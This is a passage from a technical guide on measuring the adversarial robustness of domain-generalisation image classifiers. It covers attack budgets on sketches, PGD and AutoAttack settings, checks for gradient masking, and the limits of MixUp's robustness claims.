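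Cropping and resizing should come before the attack, so that the budget applies to the pixels the network receives. Random augmentations should be turned off during testing. *Variational Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (2021), for example, trains on 224 × 224 crops of PACS images with random cropping and flipping. If these augmentations stayed on during testing, the attacker might compute a perturbation for one crop and the network might then classify another. The perturbation would then be misaligned with the image, and the model would look more robust than it is.

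Batch normalisation can undermine the test if a developer leaves the network in training mode. A batch-normalisation layer rescales the network's internal features using a mean and variance. In evaluation mode it uses averages stored during training, but in training mode it computes these values from the current batch of images. Testing on sketches in training mode therefore adapts the layer to the sketches, and the target domain is no longer unseen. The predicted label of each sketch then also depends on the others in the batch, so an attacker who alters one image can change the predictions for the rest. In many implementations, each pass also updates the stored averages, so the attacked sketches permanently change the model.

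The developer should therefore switch the model to evaluation mode before computing the first attack gradient and keep it there until the final score has been computed. Pixel gradients can still be computed in this mode.

### A fixed budget on mostly white sketches

The same ε gives a weaker attack, in one sense, on a PACS sketch than on a photograph, because clipping cancels more of the changes. Most of a sketch is blank paper, and a pure white pixel already has the maximum value of 1, so it can only get darker. Pure black pixels can only get lighter, whereas most pixels in a photograph can move either way. If every pixel in a sketch were pure white or pure black, and the gradient were positive and negative equally often, clipping would cancel half of the FGSM changes. The predicted rise in loss would then be about half what the same gradient would produce on a mid-grey image.

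The perturbation may also be easier to notice, since faint speckles probably stand out more on blank paper than on grass or fur. Fronteau and colleagues found something similar with scanned documents, which also tend to have light backgrounds. A black-box attack that uses random changes produced pages that were blurry and darker than genuine ones. They attribute this to the attack not accounting for how bright documents are.

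But a noticeable change may still leave the drawing recognisable. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that each pixel of a handwritten digit shows little more than whether there is ink, so a classifier should withstand a change of 0.25 in either direction. People can still read digits changed this much. The same reasoning seems to apply to line drawings. However, Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

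The right budget therefore depends on the purpose of the test. If the attack must go unnoticed, a sketch may need a smaller ε than a photograph, but if the drawing only has to stay recognisable, it may allow a much larger one. Carlini and colleagues say that both ε and the distance measure should suit the task, and suggest that for binary features it may be better to limit how many features change than how much each one changes. On a sketch, this would mean adding or erasing a few points of ink. A fixed ε is fine for comparing two models on the same sketches, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model is more robust on sketches than on photographs.

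Another choice is whether the attack can add colour to a black-and-white sketch. The sketch enters the network as three identical colour channels, but the standard attack changes each channel separately and so adds faint colours. If the deployed system converts images to grey first, the attacked model should include that conversion. The attacker can then change effectively 50,176 values instead of 150,528.

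Fronteau and colleagues tested the conversion as a defence. Under the basic iterative method, it raised one document network's accuracy from 0% to 76.9%, but the other's only from 0.3% to 0.4%. The first network's accuracy fell to 16.8% when the attack added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The rise to 76.9% therefore mostly reflects a weakness in the basic iterative method.

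### Attacking the internal representation

PGD can also change a network's internal features instead of its pixels. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, split the network into a part that turns an image x into a list of features z, and a last layer h that turns the features into a label. Their attack solves

$$\max_{z'}\ \ell\big(h(z'),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z'-z\|_2\le\varepsilon_g$$

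The attacker changes the features directly, without needing an image that would produce them. This is much easier to analyse than a pixel attack because the last layer is linear. The attacker can reduce the margin between the true class y and another class k by exactly ε_g‖w_y − w_k‖₂, where w_y and w_k are the last layer's weights for those classes. The FGSM calculation for a linear model gave the same kind of result with the ℓ1 norm.

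Many domain generalisation methods train the network to make the features of different source domains look alike, in the hope that the features of an unseen domain will then lie close to them too. Mehra and colleagues asked how badly such a model could do on a domain at a given distance from the sources. They measured distance as the root-mean-square distance that the features of one set of images must move to match those of another. Because each network's features have an arbitrary scale, they divided this by the distance needed to move every source image's features just far enough to be misclassified.

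At each distance, they computed a worst-case loss over all possible sets of features and compared it with the loss on corrupted images, on images attacked with ordinary PGD, and on features attacked with PGD. For a model trained on rotated handwritten digits, the worst-case loss was far higher than any of the others. PGD gives every image the same budget, whereas the worst case can move some images a long way and leave others unchanged. So even a strong attack with a fixed budget per image can miss more harmful shifts.

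Mehra and colleagues trained a model on the cartoons and sketches in PACS with a method that aligns their features. Paintings and photographs were about equally far from these training domains, but the model labelled 73.2% of the paintings correctly and 91.6% of the photographs. The loss on photographs was 0.35, while the worst-case loss at the same distance was 2.14. A good result on one unseen domain is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on others equally close to the training domains.

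The worst case could be too pessimistic because it may contain features that no real image produces. Mehra and colleagues checked this on the rotated digits by searching only over features that an actual input can produce, and found very similar losses. They did not report this check for PACS, where the images and the network are much larger. The feature attack also leaves out most of the network. A model could have wide margins between its features and still be easy to fool if small pixel changes move those features a long way, so measuring robust accuracy on sketches still requires attacking the pixels.

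## Varying the attack's strength and checking that it works

A single FGSM or PGD score shows accuracy at one attack strength. A developer can see how accuracy falls under stronger attacks by repeating the test with a larger budget ε or, for PGD, more steps K. Both changes usually lower accuracy, but for different reasons.

### Budget and number of steps

An attacker with an ε of 4/255 can make every change that an ε of 2/255 permits, and many others. True robust accuracy therefore never rises as ε increases, and it reaches zero once ε is large enough. A larger K lets PGD search the changes permitted by a given ε more thoroughly, so measured accuracy should fall towards the true value for that ε and then level off.

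This is only true if the steps are long enough. Each step moves a pixel value by at most α, so after K steps from the clean image

$$\text{largest possible change}=\min(\varepsilon,\ K\alpha)$$

With ε = 8/255 and α = 1/255, two steps can change a pixel value by at most 2/255 and four steps by at most 4/255. Until the number of steps K reaches 8, each extra step also allows a larger change, so the curve mixes the effect of more steps with the effect of larger changes. A random start doesn't solve this, because it can shift pixel values by up to ε but in random directions that do little harm, and the attack can then move them by at most K × α.

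A plot of accuracy against K is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states ε and α. Hemati and colleagues report only K for their PGD results, so a fall in accuracy could come from a better search or from a larger change to the image.

Setting α to a fixed fraction of ε avoids the problem. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses α = 0.25ε and 20 steps. At any ε, eight of these steps move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so 20 steps can cross the range two and a half times. A developer who wants a curve over the number of steps, K, could use this step size and start at K = 8.

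Adding more steps may make little difference against a network with ordinary training. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) attacked an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, and the attack needed only three steps to fool the network on the median image. Some images can take thousands, so the number of steps, K, matters most for models that resist the attack.

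### Reading an accuracy curve

The more useful curve plots accuracy on the target domain against ε. It starts at clean target accuracy, and the drop from there as ε grows is the loss from the attack. The loss from domain shift is the gap between clean accuracy on source validation images and clean target accuracy. These invented figures show two models tested on sketches.

| | Source images, clean | Sketches, clean | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 |
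|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, accuracy | 96% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 12% | 0% |
| Model B, accuracy | 92% | 60% | 51% | 36% | 15% | 3% |
| Model A, share kept | | 100% | 75% | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| Model B, share kept | | 100% | 85% | 60% | 25% | 5% |

At ε = 0.5/255, both models are 56 points below their accuracy on clean source images. Model A lost 16 of those points to domain shift and 40 to the attack, while model B lost 32 to domain shift and 24 to the attack. Although their robust accuracies are only four points apart, improving model A would mainly mean making it more resistant to attack, while improving model B would mainly mean making it more accurate on sketches.

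The lower half of the table shows the share of its original accuracy that each model keeps under attack, calculated by dividing each point on its curve by the curve's starting point. At the two smallest budgets, model A labels more attacked sketches correctly, but model B keeps a larger share of its accuracy. By ε = 1/255, model B leads on both measures. The choice of model should depend on robust accuracy, while the share helps show whether a training method made the network harder to attack or only better at sketches.

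A developer can also plot the same model's curve on source images, to see whether it loses a larger share of its accuracy on sketches. But an attack with the same ε may not be equally strong in both domains. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let PGD change only a random subset of the pixel values in ImageNet photographs. With an ℓ∞ budget, its success depended almost entirely on ε multiplied by the fraction of values it could change. So if clipping on white paper cancels half of the changes to a sketch, an ε of 2/255 may act more like 1/255. This estimate is rough, because clipping doesn't cancel changes at random.

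PGD needs a separate run for each ε, but some attacks give the whole curve at once. They search for the smallest change that fools the network on each image. If that change has size rₖ for image k, robust accuracy at budget ε is

$$A(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{h(x_k)=y_k\ \text{and}\ r_k>\varepsilon\}$$

With PGD, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over ε for each image, which is cheaper than attacking every image at every budget.

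### Why several budgets are better than one

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested models at four attack budgets. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and SIP-S, their variant of adversarial training. Adversarial training uses freshly attacked images, and SIP-S does not attack the pixels that matter most to another trained network. The table shows their results for a large network on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

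| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.55% | 37.51% | 5.62% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 83.85% | 80.07% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
| SIP-S | 86.07% | 81.26% | 75.73% | 63.04% | 36.50% |

SIP-S has 1.2 points higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training at an attack budget of 1/255, roughly the same at 2/255 and 9.0 points lower at 8/255. Which method looks better therefore depends on which budget a paper reports. Here too, the ranking also depends on the measure. At 1/255, SIP-S has the higher robust accuracy but keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack (94.4%, compared with 95.5% for standard adversarial training).

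If the attack has to escape notice, the results at 1/255 and 2/255 deserve more weight. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people a mix of clean and attacked bird photographs. The participants nearly always missed the smallest changes, but they identified most of the attacked images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. They had seen examples and knew to look for tampering, so people who aren't expecting an attack would probably notice less.

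Large budgets also can't rank models with ordinary training, because every such model in the study scored 0% at 8/255. The problem is worse with larger images. Networks usually receive PACS images at 224 × 224, and on bird photographs of that size, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.72% to 0.15% at 1/255. PACS models may withstand slightly larger budgets, since telling 200 bird species apart is much harder than telling a horse from a guitar. Still, comparing ERM with MixUp on PACS probably requires some budgets below one brightness step (1/255). Saving an image in 8 bits can erase changes that small, so these budgets are useful for comparing models but don't represent a realistic threat.

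*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that the choice of ε can heavily bias a ranking, and recommends whole curves of robustness against ε as the standard tool. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) reduces each curve to one number. It takes the best robustness of any model in a pool at each ε, then adds up how far a given model falls short of that across the whole range. This avoids the arbitrary choice of one ε, but the number doesn't show where two curves cross, and it depends on which other models are in the pool. For a handful of models on sketches, the curves are more informative.

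### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with robustness. In gradient masking, a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause this:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values and rounding has no useful derivative.
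- Stochastic gradients change from one pass to the next because the defence adds randomness.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations, such as feeding a network's output back into it many times.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences whose developers had claimed white-box robustness at a 2018 conference. Seven relied on one of these effects, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

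A network can also mask its gradients by being overconfident. PGD normally raises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the true class. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, the gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

When p_y is almost 1, every other probability is almost 0, so the sum is also close to 0 and the computer may round it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM then returns the original image and PGD stops changing the image.

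Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the network's class scores by a constant made PGD much more successful without changing any predicted label. A training method that changes only a network's confidence can therefore change its measured robustness.

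### Five checks on the attack

These checks draw on the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues and the longer checklist by Carlini and colleagues. The ones that take the least effort come first.

1. **Accuracy reaches zero at a large ε.** With ε = 1, the attacker can replace a sketch with any image at all, so a working attack should always succeed unless the network gives every image the same label. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can already turn every sketch the same grey. The network must then give them all one label, so true robust accuracy can't exceed the share of sketches in the largest class. If measured accuracy levels off above that, the attack is missing adversarial examples. Accuracy that rises with ε is another warning sign, although FGSM can cause this simply by overshooting, as in the one-pixel example.

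2. **PGD is at least as strong as FGSM at the same ε.** If it isn't, PGD may be stuck, or K × α may be too small to use the whole budget. The second is easy to rule out. The opposite gap, with high accuracy under FGSM and low accuracy under PGD, can occur in networks trained with MixUp. It doesn't mean that PGD is faulty, but it does mean that the FGSM score is poor evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using FGSM as the only attack.

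3. **More steps and restarts change little.** The developer doubles K and checks that accuracy stays about the same. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally level off within 100 or 1,000 steps of one brightness level, and that at least ten random starts work well. An image counts as fooled if any start succeeds.

4. **Black-box attacks do no better than white-box ones.** A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack that does better suggests masking. One simple black-box test is to attack sketches using an ERM network, then show the altered sketches to the model under test. The comparison should be image by image, because two attacks can have equal averages and fool different sketches.

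5. **AutoAttack agrees.** The developer runs it at the same ε on the same images. If it gives a much lower accuracy, the lower figure is the one to report.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) gives an example of how much the third check can reveal. The developers of a CIFAR-10 defence had reported 48% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.01. Tripling the step size cut that to 26%. Raising K to 50 and then to 250 cut it to 20% and then 10%, and running each attack three times cut it to 7%. Accuracy eventually fell to 0% under a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the network already mislabels and works back towards the clean one.

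Extra steps can also change which models look best. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) examined 42 image encoders, networks that turn images into features for other systems to use. Seventeen lost at least 20 points in the deeper evaluation. Using survival rates to choose 11 encoders for deep testing found only five of those 17. Choosing 11 at random would find four or five on average, so survival rates barely helped find the fragile models.

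However, a curve that levels off doesn't prove that the search was thorough. If the gradient is zero, PGD never moves and its curve is flat. With a fixed step size, PGD also has a limited set of positions near the edge of the budget, and *Stop Walking in Circles* found that it often cycles among them on images it can't fool. Extra steps then only repeat earlier ones, but a restart or a different step size can move the search somewhere new.

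The fourth check may be especially important for sketches. Croce and Hein tested nine defended models on handwritten digits, and a black-box attack matched or beat every gradient attack on all nine. For example, it reduced the accuracy of the model from Mądry and colleagues to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 90.57%. Sketches resemble these digits in having plain backgrounds and strong strokes, so gradient attacks may miss some adversarial examples in sketches too. This is speculative, but a black-box run takes little enough compute to include.

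Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers have come to treat five common warning signs as a conclusive test, although some networks mask their gradients without showing these signs. It mainly concerns defences that add random noise. An ordinary classifier trained with MixUp or extra images has no such noise at test time, so the checks are probably more reliable for it.

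The developer can use source validation images to choose α, K and the number of restarts, then repeat the checks on the target images. This keeps target results from influencing the choice of model.

### What AutoAttack does

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, runs four attacks with fixed settings. It counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds.

The first is APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It runs for 100 steps with momentum, starting with a step size of 2ε, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the attack can fail on an overconfident network.

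The second, targeted APGD-DLR, uses the same search with a loss that overconfidence can't flatten. Its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The top of the fraction is the margin of the true class. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the loss stays the same. The targeted version tries to push the image into each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

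The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than the highest loss within the budget. It succeeds if that change is no larger than ε. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack, so it computes no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries to the network.

Each of these attacks can succeed where others fail. One CIFAR-10 defence in the study had 81.30% clean accuracy, which fell to 79.67% under APGD-CE and to 40.22% under the full set. APGD-CE alone would have made the defence look almost perfectly robust. On another defence, FAB failed completely, and accuracy was 32.34% under the best gradient attack but 20.44% under Square Attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than ten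 percentage points for 13 of them.

Much of the improvement comes from the loss. Across 43 models, standard PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84% at the setting that most often worked best. Switching to the automatic step size lowered this only to 54.00%, while keeping standard PGD and using the plain margin as the loss lowered it to 50.42%. A developer who can't run all of AutoAttack should therefore at least run PGD again with a margin loss.

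AutoAttack's default settings don't suit every domain generalisation dataset. By default it targets nine wrong classes per image, but PACS has only seven classes, which leaves six to target. The DLR loss uses the third-highest class score, so it isn't defined on Camelyon17, which has two classes. A developer would have to replace that loss, for example with a margin loss, and report the change.

Results that agree with AutoAttack's may still overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular models on RobustBench, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate.

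### FGSM and PGD compared with AutoAttack

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the robustness of 326 ImageNet models with FGSM and ten-step PGD, both at ε = 8/255. For each model, they took the geometric mean of the shares of clean accuracy kept under the two attacks. They then measured robustness again with AutoAttack.

The models ranked fairly similarly under the two protocols, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 means identical order. The average score was 0.20 under FGSM and PGD but only 0.04 under AutoAttack. Hesse and colleagues conclude that nearly all their comparisons between types of training and architecture would come out the same way under either protocol. The two exceptions they name are self-supervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning, which raised the score from 0.16 to 0.24 under FGSM and PGD, and training partly on unlabelled images,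 which raised it from 0.13 to 0.20. Neither made a difference under AutoAttack.

Their results contain a much larger disagreement that they don't discuss.

| Models | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A1, a 600-epoch training recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A1 does better than ordinary training under both protocols. But under FGSM and PGD it looks almost as good as adversarial training, while under AutoAttack networks trained with it are nearly defenceless. Someone who relied on FGSM and PGD alone could make the serious mistake of choosing A1 for a system that faces real attackers. There is a risk of the same kind of error when testing MixUp and other augmentation, which also aim to improve ordinary training without attacking the training images.

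The two protocols probably used different budgets, so their scores aren't entirely comparable. The adversarially trained models score higher under AutoAttack than under FGSM and PGD, though at the same budget they should normally score lower. The PGD formula printed by Hesse and colleagues takes ten steps of the full 8/255 and has no projection, so if their code follows it, a pixel value could move by up to 80/255. A larger PGD budget would make A1's high score even more suspicious.

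One reason Hesse and colleagues give for not using AutoAttack as their main measure is that it succeeds too often. Nearly all models without adversarial training score below 0.1 under it, so it hardly separates them. This is a problem for ranking models, but the better remedy is a smaller ε. A weaker attack at the same ε also spreads the scores out, but some of the spread then reflects how hard each model's adversarial examples are to find.

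The second kind of objection comes from Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*. They argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that a simple detector can catch nearly all of them, and that results on small images don't carry over to larger ones. But their results give no reason to prefer FGSM or PGD. On CIFAR-10, one of their detectors caught every successful image from FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, but missed about half of those from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will fool the classifier. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack also all became easier to detect as images got larger. The study didn't test attacks designed to evade the detector, and the fact that an attack is detectable doesn't protect a classifier deployed without a detector. The objection is a good reason to test smaller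 budgets, but not to replace AutoAttack with FGSM and PGD.

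## Training with MixUp: how it works and how it fares on familiar images

MixUp trains a network on blends of its training images and uses no attacks. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, presented it as a cheap way to raise clean accuracy that also made networks harder to attack. It takes two training images x_i and x_j with labels y_i and y_j, picks a weight λ between 0 and 1, and forms

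$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Each label is a list of numbers, with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.

Suppose λ is 0.7, the first image is a photograph of a dog and the second is a painting of a horse. If a pixel value is 0.9 in the photograph and 0.4 in the painting, it becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The new label is 0.7 for dog, 0.3 for horse and 0 for the other five PACS classes, and the loss is −0.7 log p_dog − 0.3 log p_horse. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives dog a probability of 0.7 and horse 0.3. If the network gave dog 0.99 and horse 0.005, the loss would be 1.60, so the loss penalizes confident answers on blends.

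The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to (λ(1 − λ))^(α−1). With α = 1, every weight is equally likely. With α = 0.2, about two thirds of draws give one image at least 90% of the weight, compared with a fifth at α = 1. As α approaches 0, MixUp becomes ordinary training. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, values from 0.1 to 0.4 worked best, and large values made the network fit its training data poorly.

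In practice, the developer draws one λ for each batch and mixes the batch with a shuffled copy of itself, which adds almost no computation. MixUp raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.4% to 77.9% after 200 passes through the data.

Mixing the labels matters as much as mixing the images. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues measured a clean error of 5.18% for ordinary training at its better setting and 4.24% for MixUp. When they blended the images but used only the label of the more heavily weighted image, the error was 5.17%, almost the same as for ordinary training. Blending three or more images was no better than blending two.

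### How MixUp penalises steep gradients

An attack follows the gradient of the loss, so a training method that makes gradients smaller should make a network harder to attack. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that MixUp does this approximately, under some strong assumptions.

Their robustness analysis covers two classes, with label y equal to 0 or 1. Let f be the network's score for an image x, which is positive if the network predicts class 1, and let q be the predicted probability of class 1. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^f) − y·f.

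This loss is linear in the label. The loss on a blend is therefore λ times the loss with the first image's label plus 1 − λ times the loss with the second's. Every pair of images occurs in both orders, so the total stays the same if each image keeps its own label and the draws of λ count in proportion to λ. Weighting a Beta(α, α) distribution in this way gives Beta(α + 1, α), and the MixUp loss over n training images becomes

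$$L_{\mathrm{mix}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}_{\lambda,j}\;\ell\big(f(x_i+(1-\lambda)(x_j-x_i)),\,y_i\big),\qquad \lambda\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+1,\alpha)$$

MixUp is thus equivalent to moving each image part of the way towards a random training image and keeping its label. The average distance moved, as a fraction of the whole, is

$$\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]=\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1}$$

This is 1/3 for α = 1 and 1/7 for α = 0.2.

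The next step expands the loss to second order around the unmoved image:

$$\ell\approx\ell_i+(1-\lambda)(q_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}(x_j-x_i)+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{2}\,q_i(1-q_i)\big(\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}(x_j-x_i)\big)^2$$

The first term, ℓ_i, is the ordinary loss. The last term penalises steep slopes of f towards other training images, and grows with the square of the slope. Another term contains the second derivatives of f. It vanishes for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, because such networks are piecewise linear.

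The middle term becomes a penalty too if the training images average to zero, which a developer can arrange by subtracting the mean image. Averaging over x_j then leaves only −x_i in the bracket. If the network also classifies x_i correctly and has no bias terms (constants added inside each layer), the middle term equals

$$\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\;|q_i-y_i|\;\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2\;\|x_i\|_2\;|\cos_i|$$

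where cos_i is the cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient.

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of η who moves along the gradient raises the loss by about η|q_i − y_i|‖∇f(x_i)‖₂. MixUp's first-order term is the same expression with E[1 − λ]‖x_i‖₂|cos_i| in place of η, so MixUp adds roughly as much loss as an attack of that size. The second-order terms match similarly.

For d pixel values, the theorem of Zhang, Deng and colleagues states

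$$\tilde L_{\mathrm{mix}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\tilde\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(x_i,y_i;\ \varepsilon_{\mathrm{mix}}\sqrt d\big),\qquad \varepsilon_{\mathrm{mix}}=R\cdot c_x\cdot\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$$

The tildes mark second-order approximations, and ℓ_adv is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an ℓ2 budget of ε_mix√d. R is the smallest |cos_i| in the training set, and c_x is a lower bound on the root-mean-square pixel value of the centred images. A low MixUp loss therefore implies a low adversarial loss on the training images. Changing every pixel value by up to ε_mix gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most ε_mix√d, so the theorem also covers an ℓ∞ budget of ε_mix.

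### How small the guaranteed budget is

The theorem guarantees little unless R is large. If c_x is 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, which is plausible for photographs, and α = 1, then ε_mix is R/12. Covering an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 would then require an R of at least 0.094, meaning the gradient at every training image would have to be at least that well aligned with the image itself. With α = 0.2, R would have to be at least 0.22.

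A random direction in the 150,528 dimensions of a PACS image typically has a cosine of about 1/388 with the image. If gradients were no better aligned with the image than this, the guaranteed budget would be about a twentieth of one brightness step. Training may improve the alignment. In an experiment by Zhang, Deng and colleagues with 100 random points in ten dimensions, R rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 as a small network trained, and the cosine exceeded 0.8 for several points. But alignment is much easier in ten dimensions than in 150,528.

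The low alignment reflects the fact that MixUp moves an image only towards other training images, whereas an attacker can move it in any direction. When sketches are the unseen domain, PACS has 6,062 source images, so the differences between one image and all the others span at most 6,061 dimensions. The second-order penalty does not constrain the slope in the remaining 144,467 or more dimensions. Random crops and flips add some directions, but an attacker needs only one that training missed.

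The approximation may also be poor at the distances involved. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found it accurate for a logistic regression and a two-layer network on two-dimensional data. But a deep network is linear only within small regions, and even an FGSM step usually takes an image out of its region. Moving an image a third of the way towards another is a far bigger step, and the expansion doesn't account for any changes of slope along the way.

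Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim only that MixUp helps against small attacks, and add that these tend to be single-step attacks. The link to single-step attacks doesn't follow from the theorem. If the bound held at the tested perturbation budget ε, it would limit the loss from every attack within that budget, including PGD. If a network resists FGSM but not PGD at the same ε, that is evidence that the budget is too large for the bound to cover or that the approximation has failed.

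The sum in the theorem also includes only training images. Zhang, Deng and colleagues don't discuss other domains, but one can infer that the bound implies nothing about them. A network could have gentle slopes around every photograph, painting and cartoon it trained on but steep ones around sketches.

### The first attacks on MixUp networks

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues attacked three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two trained ordinarily and one trained with MixUp. They used FGSM and an iterative version with ten equal steps, and let each pixel change by up to 4, presumably out of 255. In the white-box test, they attacked each network using its own gradients. In the black-box test, they made adversarial examples on the first ordinary network and tested the other two on them.

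| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, MixUp |
|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| White-box iterative FGSM | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Black-box FGSM | 43.0% | 54.0% |
| Black-box iterative FGSM | 42.7% | 59.1% |

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues describe the MixUp network as 2.7 times more robust under white-box FGSM, which is the ratio of its 24.8% accuracy to the 9.3% for ordinary training. By that measure it would be four times as robust under the iterative attack, although it classifies only 0.4% of images correctly. MixUp was slightly worse under the iterative attack on top-five accuracy, which counts the right label anywhere in the network's top five guesses, with 4.2% compared with 6.6% for ordinary training. They acknowledge that neither network withstands this attack.

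The black-box gains are larger, but the comparison favours MixUp. The network that produced the adversarial examples was trained normally, and such examples may transfer better to another network trained the same way. A fairer test would also generate examples with a second network trained with MixUp. Even then, the 59.1% would apply only to attackers who have nothing better than a substitute network.

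Zhang, Deng and colleagues ran a smaller test on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), attacking 1,000 of them with FGSM. MixUp again did better than ordinary training. They drew λ from the lopsided distribution Beta(5, 0.5), for which E[1 − λ] is 0.14, nearly the same as with α = 0.2. They did not test an iterative attack, so the experiment can't show whether MixUp would also do better against one.

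### Manifold MixUp and a suspicious win over adversarial training

Averaging pixels produces double exposures, which look unlike any real picture. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, average the network's internal features instead. For each batch, they choose a layer at random, run two sets of images up to that layer, blend the two sets of features and their labels with the same λ, and run the rest of the network on the result. The chosen layer can be the input itself, so ordinary MixUp is a special case. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network's error on clean images was 4.83% without mixing, 3.82% with MixUp and 2.95% with Manifold MixUp.

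A synthetic task shows the weakness of averaging pixels. A network had to tell which way a picture was rotated. It trained on rotations of at least 50 degrees and was tested on rotations between 10 and 30 degrees. Accuracy was 1.6% with ordinary training and 0.0% with MixUp. When Verma and colleagues blended the angles instead and generated new pictures at the blended angles, accuracy rose to 94.8%. Averaging the pixels of two rotated pictures doesn't produce a picture at an angle in between, so averaging a photograph and a cartoon may not produce a style between the two.

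MixUp helped with some milder changes that were absent from the training images, in tests without adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 53.0% to 55.6% on images rotated by up to 20 degrees. It also raised accuracy from 19.3% to 41.8% on images shrunk inside a black border, at one of the sizes tested.

Verma and colleagues also attacked their networks with white-box FGSM. For comparison, they copied the results of networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD images.

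| Training | CIFAR-10 under FGSM | SVHN under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.32% | 21.49% |
| MixUp | 71.51% | 56.98% |
| Manifold MixUp | 77.50% | 65.91% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 56.10% | 72.80% |

On CIFAR-10, MixUp is 15 points ahead of adversarial training, even though it never trains on attacked images. This lead probably overstates how robust MixUp is. Verma and colleagues found that Manifold MixUp did not significantly improve robustness against PGD, and they warn against confusing resistance to FGSM with full robustness.

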